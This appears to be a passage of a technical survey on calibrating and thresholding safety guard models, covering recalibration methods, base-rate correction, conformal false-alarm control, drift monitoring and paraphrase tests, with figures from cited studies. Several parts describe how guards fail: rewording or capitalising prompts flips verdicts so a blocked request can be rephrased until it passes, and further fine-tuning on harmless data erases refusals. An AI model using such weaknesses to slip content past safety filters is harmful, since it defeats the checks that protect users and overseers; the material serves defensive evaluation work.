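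Suppose 70% of the arguments a model might write for some prompt end in "unsafe" with an unsafe score of 0.99, and the rest end in "safe" with a score of 0.01. A single run gives one of these two scores, while the average over many runs is about 0.70. Averaging several runs should therefore make the scores less extreme, though it multiplies the compute needed.

Chegini and colleagues tested an average that needs less compute, combining one score with reasoning and one without, on the task of detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. It generally matched or beat the better of the two modes. On questions about Covid-19, at a 1% false-alarm rate, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning therefore doesn't always lower the catch rate under strict limits on false alarms. Instructing QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe"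 only if it was at least 90% certain also raised its catch rate with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%.

These experiments measure ranking at strict false-alarm limits but not ECE, so they don't show whether temperature scaling would give a reasoning filter usable probabilities at looser thresholds. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 didn't solve the problem, because filtering by these ratings caught nothing on several test sets at a 1% false-alarm rate.

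Another option is to put the reason after the verdict. The verdict then can't depend on the reason, and a service can stop generating once it has the label. Alderete and colleagues trained a small model this way, using one-sentence reasons written by a larger model. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe items labelled correctly, rose from 78.7% to 82.7%. The false alarm rate on harmless prompts that look harmful fell from 66% to 29%. Replacing the reason with a fixed sentence gave no improvement, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from a poorly chosen learning rate, because the model without reasons gained 1.7 points when the researchers halved the rate. They scored only the models' verdicts, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

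### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA.$$

The rank $r$ sets the width of the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$. (The original version of LoRA divides by $r$ instead of $\sqrt{r}$.) In the experiments by Alderete and colleagues, $r$ was 16 and LoRA trained about 8 million parameters, compared with 396 million for full fine-tuning. With fewer parameters to adjust, a LoRA filter should be less able to memorise its training items, which might leave it less overconfident. But a high learning rate can still produce large logits through a small update.

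Alderete and colleagues compared full fine-tuning and LoRA on two models with 400 million parameters each, an encoder, in which each token can draw on the whole prompt, and a decoder, which works from left to right. They trained most versions 15 times with different random seeds. At learning rates taken from earlier work, the encoder reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6% with full fine-tuning and 82.6% with LoRA. When they instead chose the best rate for each method on validation data, full fine-tuning reached 84.1% and LoRA 84.4%, a difference too small to matter by a standard they had set beforehand. The choice of rate mattered more for LoRA, whose accuracy fell to 68% at five times its original rate, while full fine-tuning still reached 83%.

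The study doesn't report expected calibration error (ECE), so it can't show which method gives better-calibrated probabilities. It does show that without a learning-rate search, an apparent difference between methods may come from the learning rate instead. The same risk applies to comparisons of calibration.

The choice of fine-tuning method also had no consistent effect on robustness. When Alderete and colleagues converted the test prompts to capital letters, the trained classifiers lost 8 to 23 points of accuracy. Full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA grew by 4.2 points on the encoder, but on the decoder LoRA went from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead. If a filter calibrated on ordinary text loses 15 points of accuracy on capitals while its confidence stays the same, it becomes overconfident by 15 points. A temperature fitted on ordinary text wouldn't correct this.

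The random seed affected results much more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. For the decoder trained to write reasons, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points on the ordinary test set, but the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that look harmful varied by 13 to 18 points. Two filters trained in the same way can score about the same on a standard test and behave very differently in use, so a developer comparing the calibration of two training methods needs several runs of each.

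### Further fine-tuning on harmless data

A company may want to adapt a published guard to its own field, such as medicine or law, by training it further on ordinary text from that field. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with three guards in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They used LoRA to train each guard for three epochs on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers with no harmful intent. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words of refusal. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%, but Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%.

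The measure is a poor fit for guard models, which normally output a label and don't refuse anything. Llama Guard 3's 5% before the extra training indicates little about how much harm it detected, since 90% of its outputs matched neither the refusal nor the compliance category. Granite Guardian's figures also look odd. The distance between its average internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero, which would mean that it no longer distinguished between them, but a numerical fault in that one run could produce the same result. For WildGuard, a second measure, the success rate of attacks as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

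These results show that harmless data can damage a guard, but not how often this happens or how it affects the probabilities. A likely risk is that the guard stops answering with a label. Training on Alpaca rewards a model for following instructions, so the probability of "safe" and "unsafe" may fall close to zero. The usual formula compares only those two logits, so it would still return a normal-looking score. A developer can detect this by comparing the total probability of the label tokens before and after the extra training.

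Labelled harmless data creates a different problem. If every new example is labelled "safe", the filter can lower its loss by moving all its scores towards "safe", which raises the miss rate. Including labelled examples of both classes from the original task should limit this shift. UniGuard is some evidence for this, because its extra training data had roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, and its F1 on ordinary benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original model's.

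Hossain and colleagues add a loss that keeps the guard's internal vectors for a small set of harmful and harmless prompts close to their original values, especially in the directions that separate the two classes. With this loss, Granite Guardian's refusal rate was 75% after the same training, and the attack success rate for WildGuard was 3.6%, lower than before any extra training. They did not measure false alarms on harmless prompts or ECE, so a developer who uses this loss still has to check both on a fixed labelled set and refit the temperature and threshold afterwards.

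## Recalibrating scores and setting thresholds

A developer can correct a filter's probabilities without retraining it, by passing each raw score through a function fitted on labelled data. The threshold comes after the correction, because a correction changes what a score of 0.9 means. In order, the work is:

1. Before training, set aside labelled items that resemble the service's traffic as the calibration set, and a second group for the audit in step 4. Keep near-copies of both out of the training data.
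2. Freeze the filter, including its instructions and the formula for its score, then fit the correction on the calibration set.
3. Adjust the scores for the share of unsafe content in real traffic, and set the threshold.
4. Measure calibration, false alarms and misses on the audit items. If the result leads to a change, the next audit needs fresh labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever the filter, its instructions, the policy or the traffic changes.

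### Corrections that need labels

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number $T$ fitted on the calibration set. At $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, because the logit difference falls from 4.6 to 2.3.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the scores and the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change the verdicts at a fixed threshold of 0.9:

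| Raw unsafe probability | After scaling with $T = 2$ | Blocked at 0.9 before | Blocked at 0.9 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | yes | no |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | no | no |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | no | no |

After this correction, only raw scores above 0.988 end up above 0.9. A service that applies it but keeps its blocking threshold at 0.9 will stop blocking messages with raw scores between 0.9 and 0.988. To keep blocking the same messages, it would have to lower the threshold to 0.75.

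Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and replaces the score with $\sigma(az + b)$, where $z$ is the logit difference. The constant $b$ corrects a lean towards one verdict. If a filter leans towards "safe", the best fit might be $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. An item with a raw score of 0.30 then gets 0.64, so its verdict at a threshold of 0.5 changes from "safe" to "unsafe". The order of the scores stays the same as long as $a$ is positive.

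Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. It sorts the calibration items by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed share of unsafe items goes down. If four equally large groups are 10%, 40%, 30% and 80% unsafe, the middle two merge and both get 0.35. This can correct a curve of any rising shape, but it needs many more labels than the other two methods because each step is estimated from only part of the data. It also gives every item on a step the same score, which loses the ranking among those items. If the top step contains no safe items, its corrected score is exactly 1, and a single safe item that later gets that score makes the log loss infinite.

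### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration and batch calibration aim to remove a language model's built-in preference for certain answers. Liu and colleagues tried both on guard models. Both methods divide the probability of each label by an estimate of the model's bias towards it, then rescale the results to add up to one.

Contextual calibration takes that estimate from an input with no content, such as a single space. Llama Guard gives a space a 75.5% probability of being safe and 24.5% of being unsafe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 75.5/24.5, or about 3. A prompt's raw score of 0.245 becomes 0.5. The method needs the guard's instructions and logits but no data. Its weakness is that it assumes an unbiased guard would be undecided about a blank message, when a good guard should lean towards "safe" because the message is harmless.

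Batch calibration instead averages the guard's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled messages and shifts the scores so that a message with the average raw score moves to 0.5. This is reasonable if about half the batch is unsafe. On ordinary traffic, however, the average score might be 0.02, and the corrected filter would flag every message that scored above that.

| Method | What it estimates | Data needed | Can change verdicts at 0.5 |
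|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one number | labelled items, a hundred or more | no |
| Platt scaling | two numbers | labelled items, somewhat more | yes |
| Isotonic regression | a rising step function | labelled items, preferably thousands | yes |
| Contextual calibration | bias on a blank input | none | yes |
| Batch calibration | average score | unlabelled traffic | yes |

The label counts in the table are rough guides, and a set with few unsafe items needs to be larger.

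### How the corrections worked on guard models

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on their nine guards. They had no separate calibration data for most benchmarks, so they fitted each guard's temperature on the 450 prompts of XSTest and used it on every benchmark. For batch calibration, they used the whole test set as the batch.

XSTest is also one of the seven prompt benchmarks in their averages, which makes temperature scaling look better than it was. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, but mostly because its ECE on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Without XSTest, the average only fell from 29.8% to 29.1%. Llama Guard 2 and WildGuard also improved slightly on the other six benchmarks, while Llama Guard 3 and both Aegis guards got worse.

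Contextual calibration gave the lowest average ECE across the seven benchmarks for four of the six prompt guards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts. But two of those benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so any correction that pushes scores towards "unsafe" lowers ECE on them. The next table leaves out these two and XSTest, and gives the average ECE, in percent, over the remaining four.

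| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 19.6 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.8 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Aegis Defensive | 18.8 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 21.7 |
| Aegis Permissive | 14.8 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| WildGuard | 21.3 | 20.0 | 35.7 | 22.4 |

On these four, contextual calibration clearly helps only Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive, and it does serious damage to WildGuard.

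Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on the all-harmful HarmBench prompts but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set. WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. Any prompt with a raw score above 0.005 becomes "unsafe", and a raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.96. The corrected WildGuard is therefore close to a filter that calls everything unsafe with complete certainty. Such a filter would have an ECE of zero on HarmBench and 69% on OpenAI's set, where 1,158 of the 1,680 prompts are safe.

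Aegis Defensive, by contrast, is biased toward "unsafe" on a blank message, so the same method lowered its scores. This reduced its ECE from 30.2% to 15.6% on OpenAI's set but raised it from 9.7% to 17.7% on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts.

Batch calibration did worst on the all-harmful sets because it treats a high average score as bias, and in those sets the high average is correct. WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench rose from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the mix of labels in the test sets distorted the calibration.

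The evidence for temperature scaling is stronger on responses. It lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards, and none of that gain comes from testing on the fitting data, because XSTest, which was used to set the temperature, isn't among the response benchmarks. The exception was MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident before scaling and whose average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration made seven of the nine guards worse on responses.

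Where the calibration items come from matters more than how many there are. Liu and colleagues also fitted temperatures on just 100 items from the training split of WildGuardMix and tested them on that dataset's test split:

| Guard | Prompts: raw | XSTest fit | WildGuardMix fit | Responses: raw | XSTest fit | WildGuardMix fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
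| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

Fitting on the 100 matching items worked better than fitting on 450 from elsewhere in every case. This agrees with the experiments described earlier, where Hu got large gains from temperatures fitted and tested on the same benchmarks, and Pham and colleagues got much smaller gains when the test format was new. The prompt figures are still poor after the better fit, probably because these three guards are biased towards "safe". Platt scaling on the same 100 items might correct that, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

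### When harmful content is rarer than in the calibration set

Calibration sets are often about half harmful, because a random sample of real traffic contains too few harmful items to learn from. The corrected scores then overstate the danger in real traffic, just as they do when the training data contains too much unsafe content. If $\pi$ is the share of unsafe items in the calibration set and $\pi'$ the share in real traffic, the fix is to multiply the odds:

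$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A score of 0.9 from a filter calibrated on traffic that is 50% harmful means the odds that an item is harmful are 9 to 1. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, dividing those odds by 99 corrects them to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

| Score calibrated at 50% harmful | Probability at 10% harmful | Probability at 1% harmful |
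|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The formula assumes that only the proportion of harmful to safe messages changes, and that each kind looks the same in real traffic as in the calibration set. That is doubtful if the harmful items came from a benchmark of blunt requests and real users are more careful. The formula also needs an estimate of $\pi'$, which will be imprecise if the sample is small. If 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen messages are harmful, the true share could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%, and a message scored 0.9 could have a 4% to 14% probability of being harmful.

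The adjustment moves every score in the same direction and keeps their order, so it has no effect on a service that sets its threshold by counting false alarms. It has a large effect if the service instead sets the threshold by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed misuse.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a miss is $\lambda$ times as bad as a false alarm. Blocking a message whose true probability of being unsafe is $s$ has an expected cost of $1-s$, and passing it has an expected cost of $\lambda s$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

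$$s > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 10$, the threshold is 0.091. If the classifier was calibrated on 50% harmful traffic but only 1% of real traffic is harmful, this threshold corresponds to a score of 0.91 on the original scale. A service that skipped the base-rate adjustment and blocked everything scoring above 0.091 on that scale would block messages with as little as a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

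Few services can estimate $\lambda$, so they tend to fix a limit on one of the two error rates instead. Kezins and colleagues tested a limit of zero misses on their BERT filter by setting the threshold at 0.13, the lowest score that any of 100 harmful test items received. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.48. Lowering it to 0.13 caught the last 14 harmful items but raised the false alarms from 6 to 59 out of 100 harmless items, and accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.705. For their Llama filter, the zero-miss limit added no false alarms, because the best-balanced threshold of 0.80 already caught every harmful item, with 3 false alarms. The number of false alarms a strict limit adds depends on how well the filter ranks harmful items above harmless ones.

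The perfect recall at 0.13 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Kezins and colleagues chose the threshold on the same items they used to measure recall. A new harmful item from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below the lowest of 100 others, so about 100 of 10,000 harmful items would be expected to fall below the threshold. The filter would also have missed all the prompts that scored 0.07 or lower in the larger ToxiGen sample.

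### Controlling false alarms by rank

The same argument about ranks gives a way to limit false alarms that doesn't depend on calibrated probabilities. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply a standard statistical method called conformal prediction to filters for phishing and spam email. They didn't test it on prompts to language models, but it works with any score. It needs a calibration set of $n$ safe items only. For a new item $x$ with score $s(x)$, it computes

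$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{safe calibration items scoring at least } s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

and the filter acts if $p(x)$ is at most the permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$. With 2,000 safe items and $\alpha = 0.01$, the filter flags a message only if at most 19 of them score as high. With fewer than 99 safe items it could never flag anything at this limit, because $p(x)$ can't get down to 0.01.

A new safe item is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it ranks in the top 1% at most 1% of the time. This holds only if the new safe items and the calibration items are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. The developer must also finalize the scoring function before using the calibration items. $p(x)$ isn't the probability that a message is harmful, or that it is safe.

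Bista and colleagues compared this with a threshold tuned on ordinary validation data, limiting false alarms to 1%. They tested a fine-tuned BERT filter and two language models that they asked to state a phishing probability.

| Filter | Distinct scores | Tuned threshold: false alarms, caught | Conformal: false alarms, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
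| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

For the two language models, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same decisions as the tuned threshold, because the models produced few distinct scores and neither method can separate emails with the same score. The conformal method can't either, so the only thresholds available for GPT-4o either produced too many false alarms or missed nearly half of the unwanted email. Averaging three randomised runs gave GPT-4o 105 distinct scores, and it then caught 73.2% of the unwanted email at a 0.5% false alarm rate.

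The conformal threshold's advantage over the tuned threshold is probably smaller than it appears in the Claude row. The validation data contained 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 4% would be very unlikely to flag only 1% of them. Unless the validation emails differed from the test emails, the tuned threshold was probably placed inside a block of tied scores. A developer who counted ties correctly might have got much the same result without the conformal method. The BERT comparison has few ties and is more typical of a trained filter. In that comparison, with unwanted email simulated at 2% of the total, the conformal threshold produced about 25 fewer false alarms per 10,000 emails.

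The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, and it may not hold on data from a different source. When Bista and colleagues calibrated the BERT filter on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the limit. The guarantee also applies only on average over possible calibration sets, so a filter calibrated on one small set can exceed the limit. With 100 safe items, BERT's false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% but varied by 0.6 points from one set to another, compared with 0.2 points for sets of 1,000, the minimum size Bista and colleagues recommend.

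A further risk is that the calibration set contains harmful content mislabelled as safe. If 1% of the 2,000 "safe" items are really harmful, those 20 items may have the 20 highest scores, and the filter would then flag a new message only if it outscored at least one of them. A service that builds its calibration set from unreviewed traffic should have people check the highest-scoring items.

### One score for policies of different strictness

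A threshold can also set how strict a policy is, but only if the scores reflect how severe the harm is. Training a guard on "safe" and "unsafe" labels doesn't teach it to score mildly harmful content lower than extremely harmful content once it is confident that both are unsafe. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to output a severity score from 0 to 100. A strict policy blocks content that scores 20 or higher, a moderate one 40 or higher and a loose one 60 or higher. A service can instead fit its own threshold on labelled examples.

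They call the score calibrated, but not in the sense used so far. A score of 60 means that the content sits at the border between moderate and high severity on their scale, not that 60% of such items are unsafe. To get probabilities, a service would have to fit them separately for each policy, for instance with Platt scaling.

To get training scores, Ding and colleagues had a language model rate each item against a written rubric, then adjusted the ratings to agree with the datasets' existing labels. They compressed ratings for "safe" items into the range 0 to 40 and ratings for "unsafe" items into 40 to 100. This raised the model's agreement with human severity ratings of prompts from 69.9% to 72.1%. But it also moves an unsafe item rated 45 (moderate) up to 67 (high), so a loose policy with its threshold at 60 would block content it is meant to allow. That may be one reason fitted thresholds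 did better than the standard ones under the loose policy.

The table gives F1 in percent for prompts in their test set, FlexBench. The other guards also had a threshold fitted for each policy, on 400 validation prompts. The first row is calculated from the share of unsafe items.

| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
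| WildGuard 7B | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, standard thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, fitted thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

FlexGuard leads by a wide margin under the moderate and loose policies, and training on severity seems to be the cause. A version trained from the same base model on only safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.3% across the three policies, compared with 81.8% for FlexGuard.

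The drop in F1 from the strict policy to the loose one overstates how badly the other guards adapt. Half of FlexBench is unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter is under the loose one, and F1 falls as unsafe items become rarer, even if a filter's error rates stay the same. For example, a filter that catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would drop from 84% to 76%. This effect could explain all of FlexGuard's 6-point drop, but not all of Qwen3Guard's 16-point drop.

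Llama Guard 3's strict result shows a danger in choosing a threshold to maximize F1. Its F1 of 66.7% is exactly what a filter scores by flagging everything when half the items are unsafe, so the fitting procedure almost certainly chose a threshold that flags everything. On real traffic, that threshold would block everything. Choosing a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate on harmless traffic below a set limit avoids this.

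### Two filters that share one false-alarm budget

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published an example of that approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They trained one filter for prompts and one for answers on synthetic examples, which a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Either filter can block a conversation, so one filter's false alarms add to the other's, and the total can exceed a limit that each filter meets separately.

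They therefore searched over pairs of thresholds and kept those that held the whole system's false alarms within three limits: at most 0.5 points more than the unguarded model on real multi-turn conversations, at most 5% on real single-turn questions, and at most 5 points more on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. They then chose the remaining pair that blocked the most jailbreak attempts.

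The filter for answers scores the text after every token and stops the answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold. Whether it stops an answer therefore depends on the answer's highest score, and a long harmless answer gives it more chances to make a mistake. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms per token would stop most long answers, so calibration data for such a filter should record the maximum score over each complete answer. Sharma and colleagues partly built this maximum into training by gradually switching from the score at each token to the highest score so far.

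With the chosen thresholds, a version aimed at chemical weapons refused 0.38 percentage points more of a sample of 5,000 real conversations than the model without filters. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, had refused about 44% of traffic. The later version refused less partly because of its thresholds and partly because of better training data, so the difference can't be attributed to robustness tuning alone.

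The average false-alarm rate across all traffic hides the users who are most affected. Sharma and colleagues report that false alarms rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions, which are rare in general traffic and close to what the filter is meant to block. A chemistry teacher could face many refusals while the overall rate stays low. The audit should include a separate set of harmless questions from the field the filter covers. These results are from 2025, and Anthropic has since published a newer version of the system.

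### Auditing, and starting again when traffic changes

An audit needs enough labels to detect when a filter exceeds its error limit. With 1,000 safe items and a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the observed rate will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 300 items, a filter with twice the allowed false-alarm rate could easily appear to meet the limit. Misses are harder to audit because harmful messages are rare and the missed ones are among the messages the filter passed. Labelling a random sample of passed messages, plus extra ones that scored just below the threshold, makes better use of reviewers than sampling all traffic evenly. Weighting the results then corrects for the extra messages.

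Labelling all traffic continuously is too expensive, so it helps to have a signal that the traffic has changed enough to require a new audit. The share of messages blocked is a poor signal because it doesn't change when new kinds of harm appear that the filter doesn't recognise. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose a better signal and test a complete cycle of alarm, audit and repair.

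One method trains two small linear probes on the internal state of a frozen guard model. The first estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the second does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. Each has its own Platt scaling. The probes are separate because a wrong "safe" verdict is a miss, a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm, and the signs of the two can be quite different. Using two probes instead of one improved agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons. Once the probes were separate, giving each its own Platt scaling added almost nothing.

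The system reverses the verdict when the estimated probability of an error exceeds one half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts and responses, this raised Llama Guard 3's agreement with the policy from 86.4% to 92.6%. The system caught 70% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 had passed, but false alarms rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. The reference labels came from a language model applying a written policy, though agreement with human labels also rose.

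The monitor counts how often these same error estimates are high and raises an alarm when the count stays above its usual level, so it needs no labels. Sandoval and Topcu simulated change by gradually adding a category of harm that they had kept out of the probes' training, raising it from 0% to 30% of traffic over 19,000 items. The monitor detected the change in all ten runs for each of the ten categories. The median alarm came about 7,300 items into the change, when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs in which the mix of traffic did not change.

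A much simpler monitor, which used a standard statistical test to compare the guard's recent scores with older ones, did nearly as well. It also caught all 100 simulated changes, at a median of 13.4% of traffic and with no false alarms. It suits services that have access to a filter's scores but not its internal state.

After an alarm, the procedure labels 300 fresh items, refits the probes and their scaling, and tests the result on another 300 items. It accepts the repair if the share of harm caught and the false-alarm rate are each within 5 points of their old values. Otherwise it tries again with more labels, up to four times. The procedure reached an accepted repair in 79 of 100 simulated changes, using a median of 600 labels. It reached one in 87 when it could use as many labels as the data could supply.

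Those numbers somewhat overstate how well the repair works. The refitted probes caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. Many repairs therefore passed because the change had done little damage. With 300 test items, the measured share of harm caught also has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance. A service that copies the procedure should use a larger test set if possible.

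When the repair fails, the last resort is to fine-tune the guard itself. Sandoval and Topcu did this for one change, using five training runs. The guard caught 6.3 points more harm on average, but four of the five runs exceeded the limit on false alarms until they refitted the probe on the new model. This small test directly shows why a retrained filter needs its correction and threshold fitted again.

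Repeated repairs can also make the monitor less likely to detect new harms, because the new mix of traffic becomes its baseline after each accepted repair. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced one harm after another, the last new category set off no alarm in two of the five sequences. Since labelling starts only after an alarm, nobody would label examples of these missed harms. Real traffic may also drift in ways that adding one category at a time doesn't imitate. Labelling a small random sample every week or month, whether or not an alarm has sounded, covers both cases.

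## Testing whether rewording or reformatting changes the verdict

Recalibration corrects a filter's scores on average, but two wordings of the same request can still get very different scores. A user can then rephrase a blocked request until it passes, and the filter can block a harmless request because of its wording. A paraphrase test measures how often rewording changes the verdict. It needs no safety labels because it only compares the filter's verdicts on different wordings of the same request.

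### Running a paraphrase test

1. Choose items kept out of training, both safe and unsafe, including some that score near the threshold. (Rewording the training items themselves tests for memorisation, which is a different question.)
2. Write or generate the same number of rewordings for every item, in several styles. Capital letters and other formats, such as an agent log, belong in the test too.
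3. Check that each rewording keeps the meaning, and discard those that don't.
4. Score the original, score it again unchanged, then score every rewording, using the service's own instructions and threshold.
5. Report how often the verdict changes, in which direction, and how far apart the scores are.

Step 3 takes the most work. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards that allow or block an AI agent's actions. They had a language model reword and translate 58 user requests. The model had to keep every file name, date, amount and link, and it couldn't add urgency or permission. Two language models from different companies then compared each version with the original, and people read all 580 texts in the planned set, rejecting none and repairing one.

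Step 4 includes a repeat score because language models sometimes give different verdicts on identical input. *Style Over Substance* (2026) calls the rate of such changes the noise floor, and counts a change of tone as having an effect only if it flips more verdicts than that. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts in 6.8% of pairs of identical runs. When its instructions were reworded, 7% to 9% of its verdicts flipped, so most of those flips were noise. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured the noise floor with a placebo that changed only a few spaces. The placebo flipped 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, while typing errors flipped 12.4%.

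Testers have to decide in advance how to count outputs that contain no readable verdict. Weng and colleagues measured a flip rate above noise of 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash when they left these cases out, and 26.6% when they counted each one as a flip.

A filter can change many verdicts without becoming stricter or more lenient overall, so the direction of the flips matters as well as their number. *Context Over Content* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. If 40 of 1,000 items flip from safe to unsafe and 15 flip from unsafe to safe, the statistic is $(40-15)^2/(40+15) = 11.4$, which indicates far more imbalance than chance would normally produce. With 30 flips in each direction, the statistic is zero, although 6% of the verdicts changed.

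### Why flip rates from different tests aren't comparable

The label flip rate counts an item if at least one rewording changes its verdict, so it rises with the number of rewordings. If each rewording flips the verdict independently with probability $f$, the label flip rate with $k$ rewordings is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

In practice, flips tend to cluster in certain items, which slows the rise. The table compares two invented filters. In both, a rewording has an average 5% chance of changing the verdict.

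| Rewordings per item | Every item flips 5% of the time | One item in ten flips half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |

A test with 20 rewordings could therefore report a label flip rate of 64% for a filter that a single-rewording test puts at 5%. Reports should give $k$ and also the share of individual rewordings that change the verdict, which doesn't depend on $k$. To compare with a smaller test, suppose an item has $m$ rewordings and $d$ of them flip the verdict. The chance that a random $k$ of them include at least one flip is

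$$1 - \binom{m-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}.$$

If 3 of an item's 20 rewordings flip the verdict, a random sample of $k = 5$ of them has a 60% chance of including at least one flip. Averaging this chance over all items gives the expected label flip rate for a five-rewording test.

Counting verdict flips at a single threshold can miss instability that shows up in the spread of scores. If rewordings of a request get unsafe probabilities from 0.55 to 0.99, the verdict never flips at a threshold of 0.5, but a service that blocks above 0.9 would block some rewordings and allow others. Spread also depends on calibration, so a comparison of two filters should use recalibrated scores. For example, temperature scaling with $T = 3$ moves scores of 0.999 and 0.90 further apart, to 0.91 and 0.68.

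### Six guard models on reworded responses

Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote responses to ToxiGen prompts, reworded the responses, and judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. Each guard gave every version a safety score of 1 minus the unsafe probability. The table gives label flip rates at a threshold of 0.5, grouped by the original response's score.

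| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | In between | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the middle group are unsurprising, because a small change in score is enough to cause one. Flips in the first column are more serious, because they involve responses that a guard confidently classified as unsafe. Between a third and three quarters of those responses got a "safe" verdict on at least one rewording.

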